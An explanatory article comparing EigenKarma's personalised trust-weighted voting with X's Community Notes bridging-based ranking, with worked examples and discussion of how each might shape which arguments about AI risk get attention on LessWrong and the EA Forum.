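A group of AI safety volunteers built an alternative called EigenKarma, which weights each vote by how much the reader trusts the voter. The social network X (formerly Twitter) looks for approval of its fact-checks from people who usually disagree. Either method could change which arguments about AI risk get attention, even if everyone voted as they do now.

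### A different score for every reader

Henrik Karlsson introduced the system to both forums in February 2023, in a post called *EigenKarma*. He argued that online communities tend to decay as they grow, because newcomers' votes reward simpler writing, and that AI-run accounts would make this worse. EigenKarma, which has no global score, records a little trust in someone when you upvote their writing, and passes some of that trust on to the people they have upvoted.

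The method is based on work by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, who wanted to help people on file-sharing networks avoid fake files. Their algorithm first turns each person's positive ratings into shares that add up to 1. It then repeats one calculation until the numbers settle:

t(k+1) = (1 − a)Cᵀt(k) + a·p

Here t(k) lists everyone's trust after k rounds, and C records what share of each person's upvotes went to each other person. In every round, people pass most of their trust to those they have upvoted, and a fraction a of the trust returns to the starting point p. Kamvar and colleagues used a few trusted users as the starting point and got one set of scores for the whole network. Starting from a single reader gives that reader's personal scores, a version called personalised PageRank after Google's method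 of ranking web pages by the links between them. One LessWrong commenter understood EigenKarma to be essentially PageRank with votes in place of links.

Suppose Nora has given three upvotes to Omar and one to Priya. Omar has upvoted only Priya, and Priya has upvoted only Nora. If a is 0.2 and all the trust starts with Nora, the scores change like this:

| Round | Nora | Omar | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
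| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Settled | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

In the first round, Nora passes on 0.8, three quarters of it to Omar. In the second, Omar passes 80% of his share to Priya. Priya ends up with a higher score than Omar, although Nora upvoted him three times as often as her, because all the trust Omar passes on goes to Priya.

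Counting the same votes from Omar's starting point gives scores of 0.28 for Nora, 0.37 for Omar and 0.35 for Priya. A stranger with a million upvotes from fake accounts gets zero from either starting point, because a personal score is positive only if a chain of trust leads from the starting user to the person being scored (*MeritRank*, 2022).

### The trial and the objections

Karlsson's team tried EigenKarma on the website Superlinear Prizes, at the AI safety organisation Apart Research and in a few other communities. People could use it through a website or a bot for the chat service Discord. The lead developer hoped for $75,000 to work on it full-time for a year. A LessWrong user who had been meaning to improve the system later called it "basically abandoned". The team seems not to have published results, so we don't know whether it helped anyone find better writing. Neither forum adopted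 it, although a member of the EA Forum's team said the existing vote weights were a rough version of the same idea, with one weighting for everybody.

Many of the objections were to treating an upvote as a sign of trust. Someone can write well about mathematics and have poor judgement about everything else. Prolific authors also gain an unfair advantage. A reader who has upvoted 20 of one author's 200 posts and all five of another's would give the first author four times as much trust. One commenter suggested capping the number of upvotes that count towards any one person.

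An EA Forum user said they were happy to upvote a great point from someone whose judgement they thought was terrible, but would hesitate if the upvote also gave that person more influence over what the user saw. A reader who worries about AI would face the same choice with every good comment by a sceptic. If such readers stopped upvoting sceptics, the two camps would lose some of the few links between them.

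Those links determine how much the camps see of each other. Suppose a forum has a worried camp and a sceptical camp, and everyone gives a fraction x of their upvotes to the other side. With a at 0.2, the sceptics' share of the trust in a worried reader's scores is:

share = 0.8x ÷ (0.2 + 1.6x)

If 5% of upvotes cross between the camps, the sceptics get 14% of the other camp's trust, however many sceptics there are. If 1% cross, they get 4%. The other camp gets the same shares of the sceptics' trust. A small group of dissenters could therefore keep its best arguments at the top of the pages its own members see, which a shared karma score doesn't allow, but most other readers would hardly see them.

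*Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) describes the same bias towards the starting user's neighbourhood and notes that starting from several people partly corrects it. In the example, a worried reader who put half of the starting trust in a sceptic would give the camps equal weight. But only readers who wanted this would do it, and they could already look for sceptical posts themselves.

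A forum could instead show everyone the scores its moderators would see. One of EigenKarma's developers suggested this to preserve a community's culture when many newcomers arrive. An EA Forum user feared that these shared scores would silence dissenters, and that personal scores would polarise the forum. With shared scores, a critic would have a score of zero for every reader if neither the moderators nor anyone in their network had upvoted them.

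EigenKarma would also make votes less secret. One of its developers confirmed that someone could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusted. Colleagues might then discover that a researcher worried about AI risk often upvoted sceptics.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes is X's system for adding short corrections or context to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. People call this kind of rule bridging-based ranking because it rewards content that bridges a divide.

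Nobody tells the software which side each volunteer is on. It infers this from the ratings, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. *Community Notes by X*, a LessWrong post from 2024, explains the model:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's tendency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater's tendency is how generously they usually rate. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint, which can be positive or negative. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the first three terms than on viewpoints, so the software explains ratings by shared viewpoint wherever it can. On X, negative viewpoints corresponded roughly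 to the political left and positive ones to the right. A note needs a helpfulness above 0.4 to appear publicly.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. Nobody is unusually generous or harsh, and the overall mean is 0.2. Ignoring the penalties, two notes might come out like this:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from 80 on the left | 80 | 48 |
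| "Helpful" ratings from 20 on the right | 0 | 16 |
| Total "helpful" ratings | 80 | 64 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. For Note B, it predicts 0.6 on the left and 0.8 on the right. The predictions for both notes match the ratings. X would show Note B but not Note A, even though Note A has 16 more positive ratings.

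In this simplified case, a note's helpfulness is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus the overall mean. Camp size makes no difference, so the 20 people on the right have as much influence as the 80 on the left.

X then checks how well each rater's past ratings predicted the final results, removes those who did badly, and runs the model again. *Community Notes by X* estimates that at least two thirds of a person's ratings must match the outcome. The post objects that this asks people both to rate honestly and to predict what others will decide. Someone who often disagrees with the result, and is often right, can also be removed. Researchers have since proposed weighting raters by how consistent they are, so that a person could disagree with the consensus without losing influence.

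### How well Community Notes works

The notes that appear publicly seem mostly accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, researchers checked 205 notes about COVID vaccines and judged 97.5% accurate. However, raters can look up a claim about vaccines in published trials, which they can't do for a claim about what AI will do in 2040.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of notes on X never appeared publicly. Some of these were presumably wrong or unnecessary, so we can't tell from this figure how many good notes X failed to show.

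Notes can also appear too late. Once X attaches a note, the post gets fewer views than similar posts without one, but many people may already have seen it by then. An analysis submitted as a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that notes appeared too slowly. The analysis was possible because X publishes its code, notes and ratings. X responded to such criticism by announcing a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

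Famous people are also harder to correct. *Community Notes by X* describes a study of 2021 data by Nicolas Pröllochs that found raters disagreed more about notes on posts by people with many followers, and were less likely to find those notes helpful. If the same happened on a forum, a bridging rule would work worst on posts by the most influential authors.

Organised groups can also try to block a note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note correcting a baseless claim that the account Shadow of Ezra made about Jacqueline Kennedy. Raters approved the note within about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it as unhelpful, and the note lost its approved status after about a day. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another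 channel. Ordinary raters might have rejected this note anyway, but the appeals show that people are trying to manipulate the system.

Any rule that requires approval from both camps gives each something like a veto, and the smaller camp needs fewer people to use it. On X, an approved note loses its status if its helpfulness score falls below 0.39. In the example, eight more right-leaning raters could push Note B below that threshold by calling it unhelpful, whereas it would take 47 more left-leaning raters. X's penalties would change the exact numbers.

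### Bridging on a forum about AI risk

One LessWrong user suggested a simpler version in which each comment would have an orange count and a blue count, one for each camp, and the site would sort comments by the smaller of the two. A comment with 40 orange votes and 3 blue ones would rank below a comment with 12 orange and 10 blue.

This could correct the double standard that LessWrong's team described. A lazy comment that pleased only worried readers would rank lower, and a careful sceptical comment would rank higher if worried readers also found it useful, even if most of them disagreed with its conclusion.

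However, the rule would also hide a correct claim that only one camp accepts. Suppose that, when most academics dismissed alignment, 90% of LessWrong users and 10% of academics had approved of a post arguing that it deserved serious study. With the same numbers as in the example, the post's helpfulness would have been 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, too low to appear. A false claim with the same support would have got the same score, because the score depends only on who approves.

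Bridging could also hide disagreement. The two sides in the second forecasting project largely agreed about how capable AI would become, but not about the chance of catastrophe. A forum that ranked posts by approval from both sides would favour posts about AI's future capabilities over posts arguing that catastrophe is likely or very unlikely. A newcomer who read only the top posts might not realise how deeply people disagree. Showing each side's vote count beside every post would avoid this, but it would also tell readers which side liked a post before they had read it.

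The main practical difficulty is finding enough voters on each side. At first, X's developers gave each person only one viewpoint number because they had too few ratings to estimate more, and a forum has far fewer. If only one of a comment's twelve voters is a sceptic, that person's vote is the only measure of what sceptics think of the comment.

The software finds whichever split best explains the votes, which may not be a split over AI. On LessWrong, it could be between people who like technical posts and people who like essays. Bridging would then reward posts that both kinds of reader enjoyed, without helping dissent about AI risk. Another LessWrong user therefore wanted to use the model to study the site's votes before changing any rankings, and thought there was about a 70% chance that the main split would have a reasonably clear meaning.

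Neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum appears to have tested bridging. Users can't test it themselves because votes are private, but staff could run the model on old votes without changing anything that readers see. They could then check whether the model placed known sceptics and known worriers on opposite sides, and which low-ranked comments would have ranked higher.

The model can only use votes from people who are still on the platform. If the firmest sceptics have already left, the model might divide the remaining members into moderately worried and very worried groups. A post that both groups liked would then count as a bridge between opponents, even if every sceptic who left would have rejected it.
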